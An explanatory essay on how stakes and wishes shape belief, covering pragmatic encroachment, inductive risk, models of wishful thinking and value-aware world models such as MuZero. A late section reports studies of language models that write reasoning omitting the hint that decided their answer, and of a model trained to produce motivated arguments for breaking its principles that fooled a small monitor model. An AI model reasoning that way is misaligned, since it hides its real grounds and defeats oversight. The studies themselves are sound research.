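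On Ross and Schroeder's own account, Stella goes on believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, because she can keep her disposition and override it while she considers the bet. Overriding it also takes less effort than dropping the belief and forming it again. But they assume that a person doesn't know something if she could not rationally act on it, so Stella still does not *know* that steel is stronger while the offer lasts. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject one of Fantl and McGrath's premises.

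Propositions that make no difference to any decision cause another problem. Weatherson noticed that assuming Julius Caesar had no breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon would change none of his own plans, so under his basic definition he would believe it. He therefore added conditions that rule out belief in anything a person thinks no more than 50% likely. Ross and Schroeder reply that this is still too lenient, because a person could count as believing three claims about Salvador Dalí's moustache that can't all be true: the number of hairs in the left half is not divisible by three, the number in the right half is not divisible by three, and at least one of the two numbers is. The first two each have a probability of about 67% and the third about 56%, so all three are above 50%.

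### Does the traveller know, but need to check anyway?

Purists hold that stakes change only what a person should do or say. Fantl and McGrath discuss two versions of this reply. Richard Foley distinguishes rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which takes account of a person's other goals. On this view, the travellers are equally rational, but the second is irresponsible if she does not check. Keith Lehrer suggests that people should be careful about giving their word when much depends on it, so saying "I know" may be inappropriate even when it is true. Lutz, in *The pragmatics of pragmatic encroachment*, similarly explains the link between knowledge and stakes by combining Ross and Schroeder's account of belief with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation.

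A purist who agrees that the first traveller knows where the train stops must still reject a premise, most naturally the second. She can say that the anxious traveller knows boarding is best but should not board, because the small chance of error matters too much. Fantl and McGrath find it incoherent to say "I know that p, but I'd better act as if it might be false". The purist can answer that the sentence only sounds odd, and that people often double-check things they know.

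As a compromise, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) propose in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that if the evidence permits more than one attitude, such as believing and suspending judgement, practical considerations can help decide between them without changing what the evidence permits.

All sides in these disputes agree that the second traveller should check, and they can agree on her credence. They disagree about whether "knowledge" is the right name for a state that is good enough for one decision but not for another.

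### Do people's judgements of knowledge change with the stakes?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to how people ordinarily use the word "know". In a well-known example from Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley, a man wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday but finds a long queue at the bank. He remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday and says he knows it will be open tomorrow. In one version little depends on the deposit, and in the other he will be in serious trouble if he doesn't make it in time.

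Researchers who ask people whether someone in a story knows something have usually found that the stakes have little effect on the answer. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) cites a large international survey that found an effect only among Spanish, Japanese and British participants. Across all its sites, 85% of people accepted the claim to know when the stakes were low and 82% when they were high. The paper's first experiment used four levels of stakes. In one story, a researcher's mistake in making a vaccine could do anything from giving one volunteer mild symptoms to killing a hundred people in agony. Francis and colleagues found no evidence that the stakes changed people's judgements of whether she knew she was making the vaccine correctly.

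Stakes do have an effect when researchers ask how many times someone must check *before* she knows. Francis and colleagues found that people asked for more checks as the stakes rose. But when the question was how many times she could check and still *not* know, many more people answered that she could never know. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (Porter, Barr, Bencherifa and colleagues, 2024) asked people from 17 populations in 11 countries both whether someone knows and how many checks she needs, and again found an effect only with the question about checks. One explanation is that people take that question to be about how careful she should be.

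A third method, which tests whether people withdraw a claim to know something, produces larger effects. In 2021, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou asked people to imagine claiming to know that the bank would be open, then receiving a phone call. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated the experiment and added a version in which the claim was about what a colleague, Peter, knew. In a second experiment, he first asked people whether they would claim to know, and continued only with those who would. The table gives the percentage who withdrew the claim, with 100 people in each group.

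| What the caller said | Claim about oneself | Claim about Peter | Claim about oneself, freely made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| A missed deposit would be a disaster | 53% | 61% | 43% |
| The bank may have stopped opening on Saturdays | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Shurakov considers this a serious challenge to the view that stakes don't affect knowledge claims. The results for Peter also don't fit the view that only the knower's own stakes matter, because the deposit mattered to the participant and not to Peter. They fit better with contextualism, the view that the standard for calling something knowledge depends on the speaker's situation.

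But standing by a claim is an action, and people may withdraw a claim to avoid blame if it turns out to be wrong. The phone call might also have made participants less confident that the bank would be open. The experiment can't rule this out because Shurakov asked how confident they were in their *answers*, not how likely they thought the bank was to be open.

### Accepting a scientific hypothesis

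Scientists face a similar question when they decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists must therefore make value judgements if their job includes accepting hypotheses. According to Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, C. West Churchman had published a version of the argument in 1948, and Carl Hempel later called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

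Jeffrey (1956) replied that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that a single hypothesis can be relevant to many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals, so no single standard of acceptance can suit both. The engineer has the same reason to give her colleague a credence of 99% instead of telling him that the shaft is sound.

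Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence of 1% is different from accepting a claim about that credence. But scientists also have to decide what to publish. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion by citing the difference between private and public decisions and the form in which advisers have to report results. Suppose a safety form lets the engineer tick only "under 1%" or "over 5%", and her credence is 3%. Either answer would mislead the reader, so it is reasonable for her to consider which mistake would do more harm.

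Value judgements can also affect the data from which scientists calculate a probability. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas continues an argument from her 2000 paper on inductive risk. In one of her examples, different groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks exaggerating dioxin's danger, while leaving them out risks understating it.

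The engineer has the same difficulty with her log. Suppose she opens a thousand noisy machines and finds six obvious cracks and eight faint lines, and that four of the faint lines are cracks and four are scratches. The true rate of cracks is 1%, but her log will give 1.4% if she counts every faint line as a crack and 0.6% if she counts none. Her colleague is deciding whether to buy a guard that costs 4 units and prevents injuries costing 500 if the shaft is cracked, so he should buy it if the rate is above 0.8%. If she leaves out the faint lines to avoid alarming people, he will wrongly decide against it, and he won't be able to tell from the 0.6% figure that she left them out.

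Recording doubtful answers in whichever way seems safer biases an ideal reasoner's conclusions, though choosing which question to ask does not. A scientist who finds six cracks and eight lines that may be cracks could instead report them separately, or count each line as half a crack. Richard Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses therefore works for the doubts she has noticed and has time to record. It can't work for all of them, because a bounded scientist has to treat some things as settled to report any probability, such as that her lamp was bright enough and that she opened the right machines.

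### Can someone be at fault for what she attends to?

Stakes affect how much evidence a person needs before she treats something as settled, and they may also affect whether she should form a belief at all. In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. An engineer who believes that a shaft is sound could infer that it is sound or made of chalk, that it is sound or made of glass, and so on without end. Each conclusion must be true if her first belief is, but she has no reason to draw it.

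The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in a 2018 paper on "junk beliefs" that the apparently harmless rule against mental clutter has large consequences. If people should follow it, good evidence is not always enough to make a belief appropriate, and what they should believe depends partly on what interests them. Those interests need not be practical. Friedman observes in *how do interests matter?* that Weatherson now also allows non-practical interests to affect knowledge.

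Suppose a factory's day shift and night shift each left three faults in the last hundred machines they serviced. The engineer knows both figures, but the night shift's mistakes come to mind whenever anyone mentions that shift, while she has to make an effort to recall the day shift's. When she has time to inspect one machine, she always picks one from the night shift. All her beliefs about the two shifts are accurate, but she never catches the day shift's mistakes.

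The philosopher Jessie Munton argues that some forms of prejudice consist entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. On that view, the engineer may be prejudiced against the night shift without believing anything false about it. The faults in this example are equally common and equally serious, so nothing justifies the engineer's uneven attention. High stakes could justify it, for instance if the night shift serviced the only machines that could injure people.

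It is less clear what kind of fault this is. McWilliams, in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, thinks it bizarre to treat how a person inquires as irrelevant to assessing her beliefs. David Thorstad, who studies inquiry by bounded agents, has argued that no specifically epistemic norms govern inquiry. He assesses inquiry by its consequences, much as decision theorists assess a question by how valuable its answer would be. On his approach, the engineer's beliefs can be faultless even if she chooses inspections irrationally.

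That distinction is useful because the two faults need different remedies. More evidence about the night shift won't help the engineer, since her credences are already right. She needs a different way to choose machines, such as a rota. Without one, her beliefs will gradually go out of date, and she will be slow to notice if the day shift becomes careless.

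## Beliefs that are valued for their own sake

So far the engineer has wanted an accurate belief about the shaft because a mistake would do damage. But suppose she fitted the shaft herself last week. A crack would be her fault, so she wants the shaft to be sound and would feel better believing it was. The high stakes still give her a reason to find out whether it is cracked, but she now also has a reason to conclude that it isn't, which may keep her from looking into the danger she most needs to examine.

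### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

The psychologist Ziva Kunda separated these two motives in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), calling the wish to be right an accuracy goal and the wish to reach a particular conclusion a directional goal. Researchers create accuracy goals by raising the stakes of a wrong judgement without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling people they will have to justify their judgements. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions, and those who were grading essays relied less on ethnic stereotypes. Telling people only after they had seen the evidence had no effect, so the higher stakes seem to have changed how they took in the evidence.

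More careful thought does not always improve a judgement. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were more likely to moderate them after reading irrelevant details about him, apparently because they thought harder about those details.

Kunda thinks that people with directional goals look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. Their search for that justification is biased. An engineer who hopes her shaft is sound may recall the many shafts she has fitted well and forget the two she fitted badly. She feels objective because everything she recalls is true, and she does not notice that she could have built a case for the opposite conclusion. If the evidence of a crack is strong enough, she fails to find a justification and accepts that the shaft is cracked.

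In the 1970s, critics argued that none of this required a motive. Someone who has usually succeeded has good reason to expect success, so an optimistic forecast may come from past experience alone. To answer them, an experiment has to change what people want while leaving their evidence the same.

### Optimal expectations

Economists have asked how much a person would distort her beliefs if she enjoyed good prospects but also had to live with her decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people get pleasure now from what they expect later. For a single choice whose payoff comes later, their measure of well-being amounts to

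W = ½ Ê[u(a)] + ½ E[u(a)],

where a is the action that looks best under the person's chosen beliefs. Ê is the average under those beliefs, and E is the average under the true probabilities. The first half is the pleasure or dread of looking ahead, and the second is what she actually gets.

Whenever a choice can vary gradually, a little optimism raises W. Suppose optimism makes the future look 0.1 units better but leads the engineer to set a machine's speed 0.1 units from the best setting. If the loss is the square of the error, she loses only 0.01. As the distortion grows, the loss eventually equals the gain.

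The engineer must either keep the machine running or stop it. If she stops, she expects −5 and gets −5, so W is −5. If she convinces herself that the noise is harmless, she expects 0, runs the machine and gets −20.9 on average, so W is −10.45. She is therefore better off with beliefs accurate enough to make her stop. But if a crack would lose only 500 units, running the machine would lose 5.9 on average and W would be −2.95. The false belief would then be optimal in this model, even though it leads to the worse decision.

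One other limit in the model is that nobody can believe in an impossible outcome. A person without a lottery ticket can't expect to win, but she may treat a real danger as impossible.

People with identical evidence can end up with opposite beliefs. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors consider an asset that has a 75% chance of a gain. In equilibrium, 78% of them overestimate the chance, at 82%, and buy, while the rest underestimate it, at 38%, and bet against them.

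### Wishful thinking with a cost of distortion

To find the optimal belief, something in the person has to know the true probabilities. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that an unconscious process does the weighing, and that it does so once, at the start of life. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, avoid dividing the person in this way. In their model she ignores the harm her mistakes will do, but finds it harder to believe something the further it departs from the evidence. She chooses an action a and a belief q to maximise

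Σ q(s) u(a, s) − (1/θ) KL(q‖p),

where p is the belief of an objective observer, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and θ measures how easily she can bend her beliefs. For a given action, the best belief is

q(s) = p(s) exp(θ u(a, s)) / Σ p(s′) exp(θ u(a, s′)).

This is the pessimistic tilt of robust control with the sign reversed, and it has the same form as the optimistic tilt in the simplified version of loss-calibrated inference. Here, though, the tilt is what the person believes rather than a by-product of a calculation, as it was in loss-calibrated inference.

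Caplin and Leahy use the model to explain procrastination. A task takes one unit of effort today. If the person waits, she is equally likely to be free tomorrow, when it will take half a unit, or busy, when she will have to put it off again and spend two units. Waiting therefore takes 1.25 units on average, so she should act now. But with θ at 1, a person who plans to wait raises her estimate of the chance that she will be free from 50% to 82%. Waiting then seems to take 0.77 units. Adding the penalty for distortion brings this to 0.99, which is still less than one unit, so she waits.

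Under the formula, an event with zero probability stays at zero, and the probability of an almost certain event has little room to rise. With two possible outcomes, the distortion is greatest when the good one is slightly less likely than the bad one. But Burgh and Melo's *Wishful Thinking Is Risky Thinking* (2023) shows that some of these results depend on how one measures distortion. With other measures, people can give a positive probability to impossible events, or rule out unpleasant events that are possible.

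The two models make opposite predictions about high stakes. The table shows the value to the engineer of keeping the machine running in each model, with θ set to 0.003 in Caplin and Leahy's. She keeps it running if that value is higher than the −5 she gets by stopping.

| Loss if the shaft cracks | True average payoff | Optimal expectations | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −5.9 | −2.95, so she runs on | −3.5, so she runs on |
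| 2000 | −20.9 | −10.45, so she stops | −4.2, so she runs on |
| 20,000 | −200.9 | −100.45, so she stops | −4.2, so she runs on |

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a large enough loss forces the runner to be realistic, but in Caplin and Leahy's, she keeps running no matter how bad a crack would be, because she can always stop believing there is one. The penalty for this is small, since a 1% danger rarely shows up in her experience. If people think this way, rare disasters are especially easy to deny.

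As with the other tilts, choices alone can't confirm that they do, so a test needs separate evidence of what people believe.

Caplin and Leahy also offer a version of their model in which a person distorts each new piece of evidence and then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with her earlier beliefs. As a result, two people who start with different views can move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

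Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, apply a similar idea to financial analysts, who react too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings and too much when forecasting its investment. In their model, both patterns arise because some beliefs are harder to distort than others. However, this is only indirect evidence of wishful thinking, because published forecasts are also statements to clients and employers.

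### Confidence as a tool

A false belief can also be useful because it changes what a person does. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed this idea in work on self-confidence and motivation from 2002 onwards. They consider people whose preferences change over time, who may plan to do something hard and then lose the will when the time comes.

Suppose an engineer is considering a repair that takes 4.5 units of effort and has an 80% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit the next day. A week ahead, she values it at 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 units and plans to do it. On the day, she counts tomorrow's benefits at half their value, so the expected benefit seems worth only 4 units, less than the effort, and she puts the repair off. If she believed the chance of success was above 90%, she would start, and would be 3.5 units better off on average. Her earlier self therefore has a reason to leave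 her overconfident, perhaps by dwelling on past successes. Brunnermeier and Parker note that people in Bénabou and Tirole's model can influence their later selves because they remember imperfectly.

Like the parents who overrate their children, the engineer here benefits from the effort her false belief produces, not from the pleasure of holding it. A firm deadline might produce the same effort without the false belief. Overconfidence would also make her start repairs that have only a 40% chance of success and lose half a unit on average.

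### Uneven scrutiny

Neither formal model explains in detail how people arrive at the beliefs they want. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez proposed that one way is to examine unwelcome evidence more thoroughly than welcome evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it changed colour, but the strip was ordinary paper that never changed. People waited longer before accepting the result if they had been told that no change meant they were ill.

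In another of their experiments, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. Those who liked him kept turning over cards, looking for something nice. Those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News.

Double-checking bad news can be sensible. If a positive test leads to an unpleasant treatment and a negative one leads to nothing, only the positive result may be worth checking. People also have a reason to check claims that conflict with what they already know, since such claims are more often wrong. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people scrutinise arguments more closely when those arguments conflict with their prior beliefs, which they need not want to be true. Uneven scrutiny biases people's beliefs only if they forget how unevenly they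 searched.

### Stopping when heads are ahead

For example, suppose a woman hopes that a coin favours heads, when it is in fact fair. She tosses it up to three times and stops as soon as she has seen more heads than tails.

| Tosses | Probability | Share of heads | Heads ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then stop | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Tails, heads, heads | 1/8 | 2/3 | Yes |
| Tails, heads, tails | 1/8 | 1/3 | No |
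| Tails, tails, heads | 1/8 | 1/3 | No |
| Tails, tails, tails | 1/8 | 0 | No |

The average share of heads is 1/2 + (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/8 = 2/3. If many people do this, five in eight will stop with heads ahead. But they will average two tosses and one head each, so half of all their tosses will be heads. As with the agents who abandoned a good option after one bad result, averaging each person's share of heads gives too much weight to those who stopped early.

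A Bayesian who knows the result of every toss is not misled by the stopping rule. Suppose she starts with 50% credence that the coin is fair and 50% that it lands heads 60% of the time. One head is 1.2 times as likely if the coin is biased as if it is fair. This ratio is the same whether she planned to toss once or to stop when heads led, because her decision to stop depends only on tosses she has already seen and, given those tosses, is equally likely whether the coin is fair or biased.

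Suppose she does this 80 times with the same fair coin and gets average results. Heads outnumber tails in 50 rounds, and she makes 160 tosses in all, half of them heads.

| What she keeps | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Every toss | 4% |
| Only the verdicts, but she remembers her stopping rule | 6% |
| Only the verdicts, which she takes for the best of three tosses | 92% |

In the last row, every verdict she remembers is true. Her conclusion is wrong because she thinks a fair coin would show heads ahead half the time, when under her rule it does so five times in eight. More rounds would make her more confident in her mistaken conclusion. An engineer who inspects a shaft until she finds a reassuring sign, then writes "sound" in the log, will mislead her colleague in the same way.

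### Do wishes change beliefs?

The strongest experiments randomly assign people a stake in an outcome. Caplin and Leahy cite one by Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec, who paid people for accurate predictions before and after giving them a stake in the result. People tended to reverse their first prediction when the stake paid more for the outcome they had thought less likely. Past experience can't explain the reversals, because only the stake had changed.

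*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants briefly saw a pattern, such as a set of tilted stripes, and had to say which kind it was. They were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money. The effect was stronger when the pattern was more ambiguous. Paying participants more for accuracy reduced the effect only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer, which fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only within the limits of the evidence.

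This result seems to conflict with error management theory, which predicts that people will see too many dangers. But the shock depended on the pattern, so spotting it earned participants only the payment for a correct answer. In Harris and colleagues' experiments, people judged severe events *more* likely when someone could act on the danger. Perhaps people exaggerate dangers they can avoid and overlook those they can't, though none of these experiments tested both.

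Wishes for good outcomes have weaker effects. Engelmann and colleagues found no wishful thinking when the patterns brought monetary gains, and according to Neuroscience News, they describe earlier research on positive outcomes as mixed. Alexander Coutts (2019) gave people a financial stake in what they were estimating and found optimism in only one of three tasks. Kai Barron (2016) looked for wishful thinking in how people updated their beliefs and found none. A general tendency to believe whatever is most rewarding would have shown up in all of these studies. The evidence better supports a narrower tendency to fend off anxiety when what people see is unclear.

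Engelmann and colleagues' participants gave answers rather than credences. An anxious participant who saw the pattern that signalled a possible shock might have felt unsure and chosen the answer she preferred. The payment for accuracy makes this less likely, since a deliberately wrong answer would lose her money without preventing the shock.

### Can a Bayesian be a wishful thinker?

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking need not break Bayes' rule. They suggest that setting a goal gives people new feelings, which they treat as evidence. If an event feels better or worse than a person expected, that surprise is informative and tends to favour the conclusion that suits her goal. Two groups with the same initial beliefs and opposite goals can then reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, each by correct Bayesian calculation. Borghi and Shankar (2025),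 in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, describe these feelings as "hidden information signals" and consider the evidence from Melnikoff and Strohminger's five experiments compelling.

The argument shows that an observer who sees only the shared facts may wrongly accuse people of bad reasoning, but not that their conclusions are accurate. Suppose the engineer knows that hoping for a sound shaft always gives her a reassuring feeling, whether or not the shaft is cracked. The feeling should not change her credence, because it is equally likely either way. If she treats it as evidence, she can predict in advance that her credence will rise, so she fails the check for a reasoner who trusts her own future beliefs. Like the woman with the coin, she would be applying Bayes' rule to a mistaken account of where her evidence came from.

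### Political personas in language models

Researchers have begun to look for motivated reasoning in language models, where it is even harder to separate a belief from a statement. In 2025, Saloni Dash and colleagues told models to play a person with a given political affiliation or gender, and measured how these personas changed the models' results on reasoning tasks. They reported that the models showed human-like motivated reasoning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models endorsed messages that used persuasion techniques. Models with a neutral persona strongly endorsed few of the messages, while partisan personas made the responses much more polarised. According to the study, these responses should not be treated as stable political attitudes.

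That warning is sound, because a model that answers like a partisan when told to play one is following an instruction, as an actor does. These results show that a persona changes a model's text and its performance on tasks, but not that it changes the model's own estimate of what is true.

Language models without personas mostly do not show the human pattern. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political studies with 8,558 human participants. In one study, people moved towards their party's position on an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. The researchers compared how average policy support varied between conditions in people and in models. The rank correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, none of them strong. Giving the models demographic personas in one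 of the studies did not reproduce the human results either.

The studies also measured text, and most of the models that wrote it were small or older. Only three models answered often enough to be compared in all four studies, and models refused more often under some conditions than others. The results are evidence against using such models in place of human respondents, but they can't show that the models have no motivated beliefs.

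### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, examined the internal activity of three small models for signs that they had settled on an answer in advance. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that did not mention the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity, to recognise these cases. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted the switch about as well as another language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. A probe applied after the reasoning did better.

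The written reasoning therefore often left out what had decided the answer. It is less clear whether the hint distorted the model's belief. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer because of one may be updating sensibly and only explaining itself badly. The probes could also often recover the hinted answer when the model did *not* follow the hint, so recovering that answer from a model doesn't show that the model believes it.

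Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, come closer to giving a model a directional goal, because they rewarded it for one kind of answer. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, in five settings. One setting rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for always recommending the safe option, the risky one, the immediate reward or the delayed one. They then gave the model written principles that required the opposite of the behavior they had rewarded.

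Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and wrote more strained arguments for ignoring them. In one case it reasoned that a racist essay would make people angry, and so help combat racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 for genuine to 5 for fully motivated. One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within a point of Gemini's.

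The arguments also misled a monitor. When Howe and Carroll showed an untrained copy of the small model only the principles and the final answer, it often detected a violation. When they added the reasoning, it approved some of the same answers, and the number of such cases grew with training. No more than two examples in 60 fooled Gemini. The small model's weakness matters in practice because companies often use small models as monitors for their speed.

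Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which in most settings had the model say what it thought the right response was before it went through the principles. That order encourages the model to defend its first answer. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, the model obeyed more often, but in most settings it still became less obedient with training.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might sincerely follow a distorted argument, or it might write one to cover a choice it had made some other way. Howe and Carroll score only the text, so their scores can't be used to distinguish these cases. A more direct test would ask the model, before and after training, how likely a risky option was to pay off. The prompt would contain no principles to argue around and would offer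 a reward only for accuracy. If training to recommend risks raised the model's estimates, it would have changed something like a belief. If the estimates stayed the same while the recommendations changed, the model would still have accurate information that its written arguments left out.

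## World models trained to predict value

Some designers of game-playing programs and robots deliberately let payoffs shape what their systems predict. These systems plan with a world model, which is learned and predicts what will happen in an environment, usually given the system's actions. The designers hope the model will be accurate wherever a decision depends on it, and accept that it may be wrong about everything else.

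### Planning with a learned model

Suppose the engineer hands her noisy machines over to a robot with a camera. The robot uses its world model to predict the results of several sequences of actions, such as running a machine for an hour and then opening it. It adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, carries out the first action of the best one, looks at the result and plans again.

A model of limited size can't predict everything the camera records. A common way to train one is to reduce its average error over all the pixels in the next picture. If a hairline crack covers 200 pixels out of a million and appears in one picture in a hundred, a model that always leaves it out gets only two pixels in a million wrong on average. Learning how shadows move across the factory wall would reduce the error much more. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes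 this as a long-standing obstacle, because predicting images takes large networks and uses much of their capacity on details irrelevant to the task.

### What the value losses compare

Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains the model on a different quantity. It uses a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from any state. For each state and action, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

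(E[V(x̂)] − E[V(x′)])²,

where x̂ is the next state according to the model and x′ is the real next state. Only the two average values enter the comparison. The loss stays the same if the model predicts a blue machine instead of a green one, or confuses two faults that would do equal damage.

The best-known program trained in this way is MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, objected to learning a model first and planning with it afterwards, because the agent then can't adapt the model to the needs of planning. MuZero learns its model, values and policy together:

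1. One network turns an observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A second network takes the hidden state and the action the agent really took next. It outputs a predicted reward and a new hidden state, and repeats this for K steps.
3. A third network estimates, from each hidden state, the value of the situation and the probability of choosing each action.
4. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets, and adjusts all three networks to reduce the differences.

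The total loss, as *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes it, is

Σₖ (policy lossₖ + value lossₖ + reward lossₖ), for k from 0 to K.

In the Atari experiments in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues set K to 5 and gave the value loss a quarter of the weight of the other two losses.

The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. The other targets depend on Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the model to explore a tree of possible actions and returns most often to promising ones. The policy target is the share of search visits each action received. The value target is the sum of the next few real rewards and the search's estimate of the value after them, with later amounts counting for less. Errors in the model can therefore affect the policy and value targets used to train it.

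MuZero does not have to reconstruct a picture from its hidden state. In the engineer's factory, a hidden state could give the right expected reward without containing any information about which part is faulty, so her colleague could not use it to order spares.

### When the loss hides the crack

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that these losses can fail even at predicting value. The losses can be what they call uncalibrated, meaning that minimising them can select a wrong model even when a correct one is available, and more data does not fix this.

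The problem arises when the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its predictions at random from a distribution. In practice, training usually compares one predicted outcome with one real outcome. Since the two draws are independent, the average loss is

E[(V(x̂) − V(x′))²] = (E[V(x̂)] − E[V(x′)])² + Var[V(x̂)] + Var[V(x′)].

The first term is the loss that value-aware learning was supposed to minimise, and the last is the same for every model. The middle term is the variance of the model's predicted values, and training can reduce it by making the predictions vary too little.

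Suppose running a noisy machine has a 1% chance of leaving a wreck worth −2000, and otherwise leaves a sound machine worth 0. The table leaves out the last term, which is always 39,600.

| What the model predicts | Average value | Squared error of the average | Added variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wreck 1% of the time | −20 | 0 | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Never a wreck | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
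| Always an in-between state worth −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model can predict only wrecks and sound machines, training will teach it that wrecks never happen, because a model that never predicts wrecks has about a hundredth of the correct model's loss. Raising the stakes does not help, because making a wreck ten times as bad would make both losses a hundred times as large.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two outcomes from the model and subtracting an estimate of the added variance. With two draws of value V₁ and V₂ and a real outcome of value V′, the corrected loss works out as

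(V₁ − V′)(V₂ − V′).

On average, this includes no variance from the model, so the correct model in the first row now scores 0 and the model that never predicts a wreck scores 400.

The third row of the table shows how a deterministic model, which always makes the same prediction from the same state and action, can avoid the problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, if the functions involved are continuous, some deterministic model gives the correct average value one step ahead even in a random environment. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that model. The in-between state also doesn't correspond to any real machine, so a model can give the correct value for the gamble without containing an estimate of how often shafts crack.

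Many recent programs add a second loss, which trains the predicted hidden state to match the encoding of what happened next. A deterministic model then tends to predict the average encoding. The value of that average encoding equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the encoding, apart from a constant, so the two losses can favor different predictions.

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which causes another problem with stochastic models. Even a perfect model may sample a wreck when the real machine survived, and training then moves the value of a wreck towards that of a sound machine. If every sample starts from the same noisy machine, the loss is lowest when wrecks and sound machines are both given a value of −20. Subtracting the variance doesn't guarantee correct values for the individual states. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected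 loss for the model and training the values separately, by comparing each state with what followed it. The original MuZero had a deterministic model, which also avoids this problem.

In a first test on 1000 small, randomly generated problems, the correction made no difference when outcomes were nearly certain, but as outcomes became more random, the corrected value-aware loss gave the most accurate values. MuZero's loss did badly even when outcomes were nearly certain, because the models began training with highly random predictions.

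They also tested it on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Correcting the flaw in MuZero's loss clearly improved the humanoids' performance but had less effect on the dogs'. A deterministic model did best with the humanoids, but stochastic models did better than deterministic ones with the dogs, even though the simulator is deterministic.

### Unfamiliar policies

A model trained with a calibrated loss can still be inaccurate where it has little data. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three deterministic games and compared the rewards the agents' models predicted with the actual rewards. The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead and got worse with each further step. They were also worse for sequences of actions that the agent was unlikely to take.

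This matters because planning is supposed to find something better than what the agent already does. In two of the games, models from early in training badly misjudged the policies their agents learned later. Like the BeanFest players who never found out that some beans were good, the agents have little data about the actions they avoid.

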